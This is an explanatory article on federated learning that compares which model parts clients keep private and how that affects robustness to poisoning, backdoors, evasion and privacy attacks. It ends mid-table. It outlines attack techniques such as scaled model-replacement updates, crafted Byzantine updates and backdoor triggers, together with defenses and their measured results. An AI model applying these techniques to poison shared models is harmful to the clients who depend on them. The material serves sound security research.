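# Which parts of a model to share in federated learning, and how the choice affects robustness to attack

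## What do federated clients send, and who can attack them?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model without collecting the training data in one place. Many participants, called clients, each train a copy of the model on their own examples and send the result to a central server, which combines the copies and sends the combined model back. A client may be a phone, a hospital or a bank. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm. According to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), Google later used the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, and more than ten drug companies used it for drug discovery.

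In the standard algorithm, every client sends the whole model. A client can instead keep part of the model private, and which part it keeps affects how well the model fits the client's own data, how much the client uploads, and what an attacker can reach.

### One round of federated averaging

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written *w*. At the start of round *t* the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current parameters. Each chosen client *k* trains on its *n*ₖ examples by stochastic gradient descent, which means many small adjustments that each lower the error on a small batch, and sends back its new parameters. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

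$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k$$

For example, suppose two clients train a model with a single parameter, currently 1.0. Client A has 300 examples and its training moves the parameter to 1.4. Client B has 100 examples and its training moves it to 0.6. The server weights each result by the client's share of the examples, so the new value is 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.2. The clients could instead send only their changes, +0.4 and −0.4, and the server would get the same value. The security literature calls these changes "updates".

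A dishonest client can increase its weight by overstating how many examples it has. If B claims 900 examples, its weight rises to 0.75 and the result drops to 0.8. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) and *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore give all clients equal weight, but this doesn't prevent a worse attack. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single client that knows what the others will send can make any fixed weighted sum equal any value it likes. With equal weights, if B knows that A will send 1.4 and wants the result to be 5.0, it sends 8.6.

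McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks gave a bad result when the networks had started from different random parameters. When both started from the same parameters and trained on separate sets of 600 images, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network. Each round of federated averaging gives clients a common starting point, but clients that keep some parts of the model private have it only for the parts they share.

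### The parts of a small image network

One network in that 2016 paper is small enough to examine part by part. It classifies MNIST images, which are 28 × 28 pixel scans of handwritten digits, and has 1,663,370 parameters.

| Layer | What it does | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 32 channels | Detects small local patterns such as edges | 832 |
| Convolution, 64 channels | Combines them into larger patterns | 51,264 |
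| Fully connected, 512 units | Turns the pattern maps into 512 features | 1,606,144 |
| Output, 10 units | Turns the features into a score for each digit | 5,130 |

The first three layers are the feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector of 512 numbers. The last layer is the head, which predicts the digit from a weighted combination of those numbers. The head is 0.3% of the model, so a client that keeps it private still uploads nearly everything. But the boundary between the two parts is a convention, and if the 512-unit layer is counted as part of the head, the private part becomes 97% of the parameters.

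Many larger image networks also contain batch-normalization layers, usually between the convolutions. Such a layer takes each channel's values over a batch of images, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then rescales and shifts the result:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

In practice, a tiny constant keeps the divisor from being zero. The network learns γ and β like any other parameters. It also keeps running averages of μ and σ² for use at test time. These come directly from the data, so a client with dark photographs will have different averages from one with bright photographs. Adding such layers after both convolutions of the MNIST network would add only 192 learned numbers and 192 running averages, but these reflect much of what is specific to a client. The phrase "sharing all parameters" is ambiguous unless it is clear whether clients also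 send the running averages.

### How clients' data differ

Real clients hold different kinds of data. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. Such data is called heterogeneous, or non-IID. It would be IID (independent and identically distributed) if the server had assigned the training examples to clients at random, because every client's data would then look alike. Heterogeneity is the main reason for keeping part of a model private.

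Most experiments split an ordinary benchmark unevenly among clients, usually by drawing proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's class proportions from Dir(α**p**), where **p** holds the overall class shares, and gave the client images in those proportions. As α approaches zero, each client holds a single class, and as α grows without limit, all clients have identical class proportions. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. With five clients per round and one local pass over the data, accuracy fell to around 35% as α shrank, compared with 86% for training on pooled data. Adding momentum at the server, so that each step carries over part of the previous ones, kept accuracy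 above 75%, so much of the loss came from the optimizer and was avoidable.

Papers define α differently, so the same value can describe different splits. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses Dir(α, …, α), with the full α for every class, whereas Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes. For ten equally common classes, 0.5 in the first convention equals 5 in the second. At α = 0.5, two images drawn from the same client's distribution belong to the same class 25% of the time in the first convention and 70% of the time in the second, compared with 10% for an even split. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) instead draws, for each class, the share that goes to each client, which also makes clients differ in size. Even when studies use the same method, their settings vary. Dao and colleagues found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 across studies of backdoor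 attacks, which is one reason those studies are hard to compare.

### Three adversaries and how to measure them

A **malicious client** tries to damage the model that all clients receive during training. It can poison its data, for example by changing labels, or edit its update directly. Researchers call the client Byzantine when they assume that it may send anything and may collude with others.

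In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make many errors, and the measure is test accuracy or, equivalently, the error rate. In one experiment by Cao and colleagues, updates tailored to a particular defense raised the model's error rate on MNIST from 0.10 to 0.90.

A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker picks a set of trigger inputs, such as images with a small pixel pattern in one corner, and a wrong label for them. Nguyen and colleagues count a backdoor as successful if the poisoned model gives the attacker's label on every trigger input and agrees with the clean model on all other inputs. Evaluating a backdoor therefore requires both the attack success rate, which is the share of trigger inputs that receive the attacker's label, and clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on all other inputs. A common way to plant a backdoor quickly is model replacement, in which the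 client trains a backdoored model *w*\* and multiplies the difference *w*\* − *w*ₜ by a factor large enough for the backdoor to survive the averaging.

The success rate also depends on when it is measured. Dao and colleagues average it over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack, and separately count how many rounds it stays above 50% after the attacker has left. They also found that when attackers optimize the trigger pattern against the current model, the trigger can reach a success rate of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning. A high rate for an optimized trigger therefore partly reflects the model's ordinary fragility and does not by itself prove that the attacker planted anything.

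A client that behaves perfectly during training can still attack other clients' predictions afterwards. It uses its own copy of the model to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong, and feeds them to the other clients. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a spammer who tunes messages against a jointly trained filter. In the paper's attack, the client computes which direction of change in each input value raises the model's loss, takes a small step that way, pulls the result back inside a fixed limit on total change, and repeats this ten times. The server cannot detect any of this because the computation happens on the attacker's machine after training.

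Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy on adversarial examples of a stated type and strength. When 40 clients shared the full model, Kim and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.00. Every client holds the same model under full sharing, so an adversarial example that fools one client's copy fools all the others. Clients that trained alone had a robust accuracy of 0.33, but their clean accuracy was only 0.38. Partial sharing might reduce this trade-off.

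One possible attacker is a server that wants to learn about clients' data. It usually follows the protocol and studies the updates it receives. McMahan and colleagues point out that if a model has one input per vocabulary word, the non-zero entries in a client's gradient reveal which words the user typed. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that infer something about the data from attacks that reconstruct the examples. Researchers evaluate membership inference, which asks whether a given record was in the training set, by the attacker's accuracy; guessing gets 50% when members and non-members are equally common. For reconstruction, they compare the rebuilt image with the original by mean squared error or measures of visual similarity. Other clients and eavesdroppers can try the same attacks with less information. According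 to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), differences between clients' data help both privacy attacks and poisoning, because unusual data leave a more distinctive mark on an update and also make malicious updates harder to detect.

Protecting against one adversary can make it harder to protect against another. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, hides each client's update from a curious server. It also prevents an honest server from inspecting individual updates to find malicious ones.

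### What the server can do about malicious clients

The standard defenses replace the plain average with an aggregation rule that is harder for attackers to manipulate. They use only what clients send, so changing which part of the model is shared changes the information available to them.

Norm clipping limits how far one client can move the model. The server computes the length of each update and scales it down if it exceeds a bound *M*. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with one attacker among the 30 clients in each round. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. Clipping needs no clean data and does not strictly require most clients to be honest. However, it limits only the size of an update, not its direction, so many small malicious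 updates can still add up.

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. Suppose five clients send changes of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 9.0 for one parameter. The mean is 2.12, the median is 0.4, and a trimmed mean that drops the largest and smallest values is 0.43. Both rules need an honest majority. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves guarantees for both, but these also assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

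Krum compares whole updates. For each one, the server adds up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *n* is the number of clients and *f* the number that may be malicious, and keeps the single update with the lowest total. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this works if 2*f* + 2 < *n* and honest updates come from one distribution; with ten clients, that allows three malicious ones. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it uses more of the honest clients' work. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves that a slightly adapted version withstands any malicious minority. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives limits on how far malicious clients can pull such a version's result away from the honest average, relative to how much the honest updates differ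 among themselves.

In FLAME, the server groups updates by direction and discards the outliers, clips the rest to their median length, and adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues assume that fewer than half the clients are malicious, but make no assumption about how the data are distributed.

Dao and colleagues tested most of these defenses in the same setup on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients of whom 10% were malicious, ten clients per round, and α = 0.5. The attack was a backdoor with a fixed pixel pattern. In one version, malicious clients attacked whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds. In the other, they attacked in a single round with scaled-up updates.

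| Defense | Attack success, 300 rounds (%) | Attack success, single round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 58.2 | 99.4 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 |
| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | not reported |
| FLAME | 84.2 | not reported |

In the long attack, an average of one client in ten was malicious. Even with this large honest majority, the median did not help, and the trimmed mean and FLAME did worse than no defense. Dao and colleagues say the median and trimmed mean failed because the poisoned updates differed so little from honest ones. Multi-Krum did well, but with the large caveat that they told the server how many updates in each round were malicious. These rules need an honest majority, but that is far from sufficient when data is uneven across clients.

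FLTrust does not need a majority of clients to be honest. The server collects a small clean dataset, fewer than 100 examples in the experiments of Cao and colleagues, and computes its own update from it in every round. Each client's update gets a trust score equal to the cosine of its angle to the server's update, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server then rescales all client updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score. On MNIST, with 60% of clients malicious and an attack designed against FLTrust, the error stayed at 0.04, the same as plain averaging without any attack. Bareilles and colleagues show that robustness, as they define it, is impossible for any rule that uses only the clients' updates once half the clients are malicious. FLTrust does need clean data that resemble the clients' data overall, and Dao and colleagues object that a server with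 clean data contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning. That objection seems too strict for digits, since anyone can label a hundred of them in an afternoon, but it is serious for hospital records.

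## How do methods choose which parts to share?

Most partial-sharing methods solve the same optimization problem and differ in where they divide the model. Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, write the shared part as *u* and client *i*'s private part as *v*ᵢ, and minimize the average client loss over all of them together:

$$\min_{u,\,v_1,\dots,v_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, F_i(u, v_i)$$

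*F*ᵢ is the average loss on client *i*'s own examples, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. In each round a client receives *u*, trains both parts on its own data, and sends back only *u*. The server never averages the private parts, so they can differ in size or architecture from one client to the next. This setup becomes full sharing when the private parts are empty, and separate training on each client when the shared part is empty.

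Some methods, such as Ditto and pFedMe, personalize models without partial sharing. Each client keeps a complete private model, and a penalty pulls it towards a complete shared one. The client needs memory for two models and still uploads every parameter. In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore classed these methods as full sharing. They found that these methods did not resist backdoors, whereas two partial-sharing methods did.

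### One extractor, two opinions

*Federated Learning with Personalization Layers* (Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) gives a case where full sharing cannot work. Users rate photographs from 1 to 5, and a fully shared model predicts one rating per photograph. If two users rate the same photograph differently, the model is wrong for at least one of them.

Suppose the extractor turns each photograph into two features, colour and faces. A vivid sunset becomes (1, 0) and a grey portrait becomes (0, 1). Anna rates the sunset 5 and the portrait 1, and Ben does the opposite. A head is a pair of weights, one per feature. With the same extractor, Anna's head (5, 1) and Ben's head (1, 5) predict each user's ratings exactly. If they shared a head, the one with the lowest squared error would be (3, 3), which predicts 3 for both photographs and misses all four ratings by two points.

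The single head also harms the extractor. With weights (3, 3), the prediction depends only on the sum of the two features, so training gives the extractor no reason to tell colour from faces. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, show the same for linear models in general. If **B**\* is the true extractor, **w**ᵢ\* is client *i*'s true head and **w̄**\* is the average head, then the best fully shared model still has a loss of

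$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\mathbf{B}^*(\bar{\mathbf{w}}^*-\mathbf{w}_i^*)\right\|^2$$

which grows as the clients' heads move apart. With private heads the minimum is zero. If the heads are also varied enough to span all the feature dimensions, as Anna's and Ben's are, the solution recovers the true feature space.

Sharing also reduces how much data each client needs. With *n* clients and *d*-dimensional inputs, the number of examples each client needs grows like *d*/*n* + log *n*, compared with *d* for a client that trains alone. A client that joins later only has to fit a head, so it needs about as many examples as there are features. The proof assumes that one linear extractor suits every client, which may not be true of real clients.

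### Sharing the extractor and keeping the head

FedPer is the simplest version. Each client trains the extractor and the head at the same time and uploads only the extractor. Arivazhagan and colleagues designed it this way because users disagree with one another and a single user has too little data to train a network alone. In their set of Flickr photographs, users had rated 160 images each on average. With 30 of those users as clients, a fully shared MobileNet (a small image network for phones) did about as well as guessing, while FedPer picked up users' preferences.

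Replacing the shared layers with a single linear layer lowered accuracy on both the Flickr photographs and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so those layers were contributing. Keeping at least one layer private mattered more than how many were private. Keeping the final layer and the block before it private worked best on CIFAR-10, and keeping only the final layer private worked best on CIFAR-100.

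Collins and colleagues kept the same division and changed the order of training. One round of their algorithm, FedRep, goes as follows:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current extractor.
2. Each chosen client loads it and takes up its own head where it last left off.
3. The client holds the extractor fixed and trains the head, for ten passes over its data in their experiments.
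4. It then holds the new head fixed and trains the extractor, for one or five passes.
5. It uploads the extractor and keeps the head. The server averages the extractors.

Clients train the head first because it has few parameters, so getting it nearly right takes little computation. The extractor then learns from errors that better head training would not have removed. Long training on the head also can't pull the shared model in conflicting directions, because the heads aren't averaged across clients.

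With the output layers private and other conditions equal, Pillutla and colleagues found that alternating updates beat simultaneous ones by only 0.02 to 0.40 percentage points on three datasets. Their analysis ties the advantage to a number χ, which measures how strongly the gradient for one part changes with the other part. When gradient noise within clients is small, the convergence bound for alternating updates is better by a factor of √(1 + χ²).

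*FedBABU* (Oh, Kim and Yun, 2021) goes further and does not train the head until federated training ends. The server draws a random head at the start, and every client trains its extractor against that same frozen head. Afterwards, each client fine-tunes the model on its own data.

Their reason came from an experiment on CIFAR-100 in which each client held at most ten classes. After each round, the server trained the whole model for one pass on a copy of 10% of the clients' data. This raised the shared model's accuracy from 14.4% to 19.2%, but lowered accuracy after each client had fine-tuned its copy from 62.7% to 49.6%. When the server trained only the extractor on the same data, fine-tuned accuracy was 60.9%, so most of the drop came from training the head.

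Oh and colleagues found that, in ordinary centralized training, a network whose head stayed random was about as accurate as a fully trained one. The extractor learns to produce features that the fixed head assigns to the correct class. The resulting model also adapts quickly. In the same CIFAR-100 setting, one pass of fine-tuning brought FedBABU to 63.3% accuracy and a fully shared model to 27.4%. After 20 passes, they reached 66.3% and 64.9%.

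FedBABU's head is private in a weaker sense than FedPer's. During training, every client, including any malicious one, has the same head, and the heads differ only once clients fine-tune.

The basic design is still in use. *Neural Federated Learning for Livestock Growth Prediction* (2026) describes a system in which farms share all of the model except the final fully connected layers. Each farm keeps its own version of those layers to reflect its growth patterns and management.

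### Sharing the top layers, or everything except normalization

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2020) made the opposite choice in *Think Locally, Act Globally*. In their algorithm, LG-FedAvg, each client has its own extractor and shares the top layers.

One reason for keeping the feature extractor private and sharing only the later layers was to upload less. In the MNIST network of McMahan and colleagues, sharing only the output layer would cut the upload to 0.3% of the model, but also sharing the 512-unit layer would raise it to 97%. Another reason was that clients may hold different kinds of data, which need different extractors. A private extractor can also remove sensitive information before it reaches the shared layers. In an income-prediction task, Liang and colleagues trained extractors to hide race and gender from a second network trained to predict them. The second network's score fell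 from 63.3 to 50.1, where 50 is chance, while income accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.1%.

In this design, the shared head can only work if its inputs mean the same thing on every client, but the private extractors could easily learn incompatible features. Liang and colleagues argue that the shared head keeps the extractors compatible because it has to predict well from every client's features. They also began with many rounds of full sharing, which gives the extractors a common starting point. On CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, 1,800 rounds of full sharing followed by 100 rounds of LG-FedAvg reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for clients that trained alone and 59.0% for full sharing throughout.

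Those 1,800 initial rounds account for nearly all the communication, so the total was 12.7 billion parameters, the same as for full sharing. Cutting them to 1,200 reduced the total to 8.5 billion and accuracy to 91.1%. This saving of a third came from stopping full sharing early, which the private extractors allowed without much loss of accuracy. The small uploads in the last 100 rounds hardly affected the total.

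*FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is designed for clients whose inputs look different even though their labels are similarly distributed. For example, hospitals may see the same diseases in similar proportions, while their scanners produce images with different brightness and contrast. FedBN shares every layer except batch normalization, so each client keeps its own scale and shift, γ and β, and its own running averages.

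For example, suppose one channel has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 on scanner A, and a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 30 on scanner B. A spot whose brightness is one standard deviation above the mean measures 120 on A and 180 on B. If each hospital normalizes with its own mean and standard deviation, the next layer receives 1.0 in both cases. If the server averages the means and variances, the next layer receives −0.2 from A and 2.2 from B for the same spot.

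Li and colleagues tested this on object photographs from four sources, with one source per client. FedBN beat full sharing on all four, most clearly on images from a digital SLR camera, where accuracy rose from 66.9% to 83.1%. But in another dataset with six picture styles, a client that trained alone on quick line drawings reached 73.1%, compared with 71.3% for FedBN. On brain scans from four institutions, FedBN did better than full sharing at three and two points worse at the fourth.

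### The same methods rank differently in different papers

The FedRep and FedBABU papers both report experiments on CIFAR-100 with 100 clients, 10% of which took part in each round. The table below gives average accuracy on clients' own test data, in percent, for the most similar settings in the two papers. Results are comparable only within a column, because the columns differ in classes per client and in the network used.

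| Method | Collins and colleagues: 20 classes per client, five-layer network | Oh and colleagues: up to 10 classes per client, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 41.3 | 61.5 |
| Full sharing, then fine-tuning | 55.4 | 67.1 |
| FedPer | 55.7 | 62.6 |
| FedRep | 56.1 | 45.9 |
| LG-FedAvg | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| FedBABU | not tested | 71.0 |

FedRep is the best method in one column but does worse than training alone in the other. The alternating order is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between FedRep and FedPer, since it made little difference in the tests by Pillutla and colleagues. The amount of training is a more likely cause. Collins and colleagues gave FedRep ten passes on the head in addition to the passes every method made on the extractor. Oh and colleagues held the total number of updates constant, and they attribute FedRep's poor result to training the extractor too little.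 Results also depend on how many clients take part in each round. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, LG-FedAvg rose from 35.8% to 70.0% when all clients took part in every round.

Fine-tuning a fully shared model competes well with partial sharing. It came within a point of FedRep's accuracy in one paper and beat both FedRep and FedPer in the other. Sometimes clients do best without sharing at all. On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and two classes each, Collins and colleagues measured 89.8% accuracy for clients that trained alone and 87.7% for FedRep. With 1,000 clients, each client had 50 examples instead of 500, and FedRep led by 83.3% to 78.3%. Accuracy alone is therefore not a decisive reason to prefer partial sharing unless clients have little data.

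### The best part to keep private depends on the task

Pillutla and colleagues made the first broad comparison of private input layers, private output layers and private adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra trainable parameters inserted into a model. In the adapter version, each client kept its adapters private and shared everything else. Later methods for large pretrained models often share only the adapters.

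The experiments used four tasks with between 823 and 1,114 clients each: predicting the next word in Stack Overflow posts, recognizing landmarks, recognizing handwritten characters and transcribing speech. Every run started from a model that clients had already trained with full sharing. The first three rows give accuracy in percent, and the last gives the word error rate, where lower is better.

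| Task | Full sharing | Full sharing, then fine-tuning | Private input layer | Private output layer | Private adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 23.82 | 25.20 | 24.44 | 25.05 | 24.82 |
| Landmarks | 51.43 | 62.85 | 53.94 | 56.64 | 66.41 |
| Characters | 93.18 | 94.13 | 93.62 | 93.57 | 94.13 |
| Speech (error) | not reported | 15.55 | 15.13 | 15.53 | 15.50 |

The differences on characters and speech are small, but the pattern makes sense. People continue the same phrase with different words, so their data differ at the output, and a private output layer helps more than the other partial options. Speakers reading aloud from books differ in voice and accent, but the text is ordinary written English, so their data differ at the input.

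The gain was largest on the Landmarks dataset. The average client had training images of 25 of the 2,028 landmarks, and about 23% of its test images showed landmarks absent from its training data. Fine-tuning the whole model on so few images makes it forget the other landmarks, and small private adapters caused less forgetting.

The private part could also be small. On the next-word task, private adapters with 1.2% of the parameters gave 72% of the improvement that a fully private model gave, and a private output layer with 14% gave nearly 90%. These figures are averages, though, and some clients, mostly ones with few examples, ended up with lower test accuracy than under full sharing. Weight decay and dropout, the usual remedies against overfitting, did not help them.

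Later work has found different sensitive parts in other architectures. *FedPerfix* (2023) reports that vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use self-attention to exchange information between them, benefit most from keeping the self-attention layers and the classifier private. *Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization* (2026) starts with full sharing and makes one more layer private at each stage, working backwards from the output. Each private layer learns from only one client's data, so the method limits overfitting by making the private layers narrower or restricting them to low-rank matrices, which have fewer free parameters.

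*PLayer-FL* (2026) uses a measurement, rather than the designer's guess, to choose which layers to share. It reports that a transition between layers useful to all clients and layers specific to a client's task becomes visible early in training. The method locates this transition with a sensitivity score, and clients share the layers before it.

### Learning what to upload

Other methods choose separately for each client, and often for each parameter. *FedSelect* (2023) builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task nearly as well by itself. Each client searches for a subnetwork to make private during training, and the server averages the rest. The personalization rate controls how readily parameters become private. On CIFAR-10 with few clients, rates of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 gave nearly the same accuracy in the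 most uneven data split, and 0.50 was slightly better in a less uneven one.

*CO-PFL* (2025) has a particularly simple rule. All parameters start out shared. After local training, the client computes how far each parameter has moved,

$$\Delta w = |w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}}|$$

and makes those that moved furthest private, up to a fixed share of the model. If four parameters moved by 0.01, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.05 and the client may keep one, it keeps the second and uploads the other three. The justification is that the client's particular data must have caused the large changes. This is a weak argument early in training, when a parameter may move a long way on every client for the same reason. The size of one client's change can't distinguish that from a real difference between clients.

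Comparing a client's model with the other clients' model avoids this problem. *FedCKA* (2026) is a method for recognizing objects in three dimensions from vehicles in different driving environments. It scores each layer by centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. The client can then keep the least similar layers private, choosing either a set percentage of the model or every layer below a similarity threshold. With a threshold, the amount that clients withhold varies between clients and rounds.

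The server then averages each layer over only the clients that still share it, and leaves the layer unchanged if nobody does. A layer can therefore lose the honest majority that some defenses need. Suppose three of ten clients are malicious and five of the seven honest ones keep a certain layer private. Three of the five clients that still send that layer are then malicious, so the median and Krum would have no guarantee for it, even though 70% of all clients are honest.

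Methods that choose which parameters to share often arrive at something close to FedPer. *FedOBP* (2026) scores each parameter and keeps only a very small subset private. In a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 90–100% of the private parameters were in the classifier. On handwritten characters, 70–80% were in the classifier and most of the rest were in the first convolution. The early designers were therefore largely right to keep the classifier private for these image tasks, although most of its parameters may not need to be private.

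### Learning what to use

A client can also upload its whole model and choose how much of the global model to use in return. In *PartialFed* (Sun, Huo and colleagues, 2021), each client loads only part of the global model at the start of a round and keeps its own values for the rest. The adaptive version learns which layers to load by minimizing the client's training loss. *FedALA* (2022) mixes the global and local values of individual parameters at the start of each round, rather than choosing between them. The rationale is that only some of the information in the global model improves a given client's model.

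pFedLA, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2022, moves the decision to the server. It uses hypernetworks, which are networks whose output is used to set up another network. In the general form that *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) describes, a hypernetwork takes a vector that represents a client and produces that client's model parameters. pFedLA's hypernetworks have the easier job of producing mixing weights. For each client and each layer, they determine how much every other client's copy of the layer should count. A client might receive an even mixture of everyone's first layer and a final layer that is 90% its own. The server adjusts the weights so as to lower that client's loss. In the basic version clients upload all their layers, because the server needs the copies to mix them.

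*FedLAFP* (2026) does something similar for large pretrained models. It gives each adapted layer of a frozen model a shared adapter and a private one, and every client learns how much weight to give the two at each layer. These weights affect only the client's own predictions, and the client always uploads the complete shared adapter.

*Take Your Pick* (2023) selects features instead of parameters. All clients use the same feature extractor, and each picks the features relevant to its data. This leaves far fewer options to choose from. In the small MNIST network, there would be 512 features instead of 1.7 million parameters.

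A client that chooses not to load a shared layer avoids whatever a malicious client has put in it. But if clients still upload the whole model, a curious server learns as much as it would under full sharing, and a malicious client can still try to poison every layer for the clients that load it.

### Few methods choose with attackers in mind

All the selection rules above are designed for accuracy on clients' ordinary data, and none accounts for how useful a parameter would be to an attacker. Robustness has rarely been an explicit goal when choosing which parts to share.

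Park, Kim and Kwon (2023), in *Localizing Partial Model for Personalized Federated Learning*, aim to resist model poisoning by dividing the model into personalized and shared parts, so that only the shared part is exposed to attack. They report better robustness than existing approaches, but reducing exposure is different from training the selection itself against an attacker. *SelectiveShield* (2025) chooses parameters to defend against a server that tries to reconstruct data from gradients. Clients keep sensitive parameters to themselves unless those parameters belong to a jointly protected set. A parameter that reveals a lot about the training data need not be one that a malicious client would want to change, so this choice does not automatically protect against poisoning.

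## Does keeping the classifier private stop backdoors?

A backdoor works only if the model gives the attacker's label to inputs with the trigger, and the head assigns the labels. When heads are private, a malicious client can still change the shared extractor, but it cannot directly change anyone else's head. Qin and colleagues found that keeping heads private was almost enough to stop a backdoor from a single malicious client. Studies with more active attackers have had much less consistent results.

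### One malicious client against private heads

Qin and colleagues ran 600 experiments on two datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, and each of its 200 clients held one person's writing. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with α = 0.5. A tenth of the clients took part in each of 1,000 rounds, and the one malicious client took part in every tenth round. It could change its own training data but had to train normally, so it could not edit or scale up its update. It used four kinds of trigger:

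- BadNet, a 3 × 3 pixel grid in the bottom right corner.
- Blended, a Hello Kitty picture mixed into the whole image at 20% strength.
- SIG, a faint wave pattern across the image.
- Edge-case, which adds no pattern. The attacker gives a wrong label to real but unusual images, such as Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks.

For the first three, the client put the trigger on half of its images. On CIFAR-10 that was about 275 of the 50,000 training images, and only one update in 100 came from the attacker. With full sharing, the BadNet trigger still succeeded 89.2% of the time on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and the Blended trigger succeeded 97.5% of the time.

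FedRep, which shares the extractor and keeps the head private, kept the success rate of the Blended attack below 20% and those of the other three attacks below 10%. FedBN, which shares everything except batch normalization, kept all four below 20% on ResNet-18. None of the attacks noticeably reduced clean accuracy under any method.

The other four methods personalize a fully shared model. Three of them gave no protection: ordinary fine-tuning, Ditto, and FedEM, in which clients share several complete models and each client mixes them in its own proportions. Weakening the penalty that ties a Ditto client's private model to the shared one lowered attack success only slightly and made training much slower. The fourth method, pFedMe, did give protection, but its advantage shrank when clients trained for six local passes per round instead of three.

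The server-side defenses that Qin and colleagues tried against the Blended attack either failed to stop it or reduced clean accuracy. Norm clipping with a bound of 1 did nothing, while a bound of 0.5 reduced both attack success and clean accuracy, as did Krum. Multi-Krum, averaging seven of the ten updates, kept clean accuracy high but didn't stop the backdoor. Private heads stopped most attacks without this loss of accuracy.

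### Why an honest head does not respond to the trigger

The shared extractor learned to recognize the trigger, even though 99% of updates came from honest clients. Qin and colleagues showed this by passing images from the attacker and four honest clients through an extractor trained with FedRep. They plotted the features with t-SNE, a method that places similar feature vectors close together on a flat map, and most of the triggered images formed a single cluster. The protection therefore came from the honest clients' heads, which had trained only on clean data and had never learned to link that cluster to the attacker's label.

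To see why clean training leaves the trigger harmless, suppose the extractor produces three features: legs, wheels and trigger. A head gives the class "horse" a score of 4 × legs and "truck" a score of 4 × wheels + *w* × trigger. A horse photograph with the trigger has the features (1, 0, 1). The malicious client has trained its head to *w* = 6, so the head scores the photograph 6 for truck and 4 for horse.

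An honest client's images never contain the trigger, so the third feature is always 0. The gradient for a weight in the head is the prediction error times the feature's value, so the gradient for *w* is always 0 too. If *w* started at 0.1, it stays at 0.1, and the client's head scores the same photograph 4 for horse and 0.1 for truck.

The same arithmetic may explain why fine-tuning a fully shared model fails. The client starts from a head in which *w* is already 6, and clean images don't push it away from that value. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the small network for up to 50 passes, and attack success stayed the same. They suggest that clients had too few clean images, and that backdoors planted with so little poison are hard to remove.

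Real features overlap more than this. If the trigger also raises the "wheels" feature, an honest client's head will lean towards "truck" even if it was never trained on the trigger. Keeping heads private does not protect against that part of a backdoor.

### Replacing the head after training

If the protection comes from a clean head, clients could train with full sharing and replace the head afterwards. Qin and colleagues call this Simple-Tuning. Each client resets the head of the finished model to random weights and retrains it on local data for ten passes, keeping the extractor fixed. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 after full sharing, in percent.

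| Network | Trigger | Attack success, original model | Attack success, old head trained further | Attack success, Simple-Tuning | Clean accuracy, before and after Simple-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
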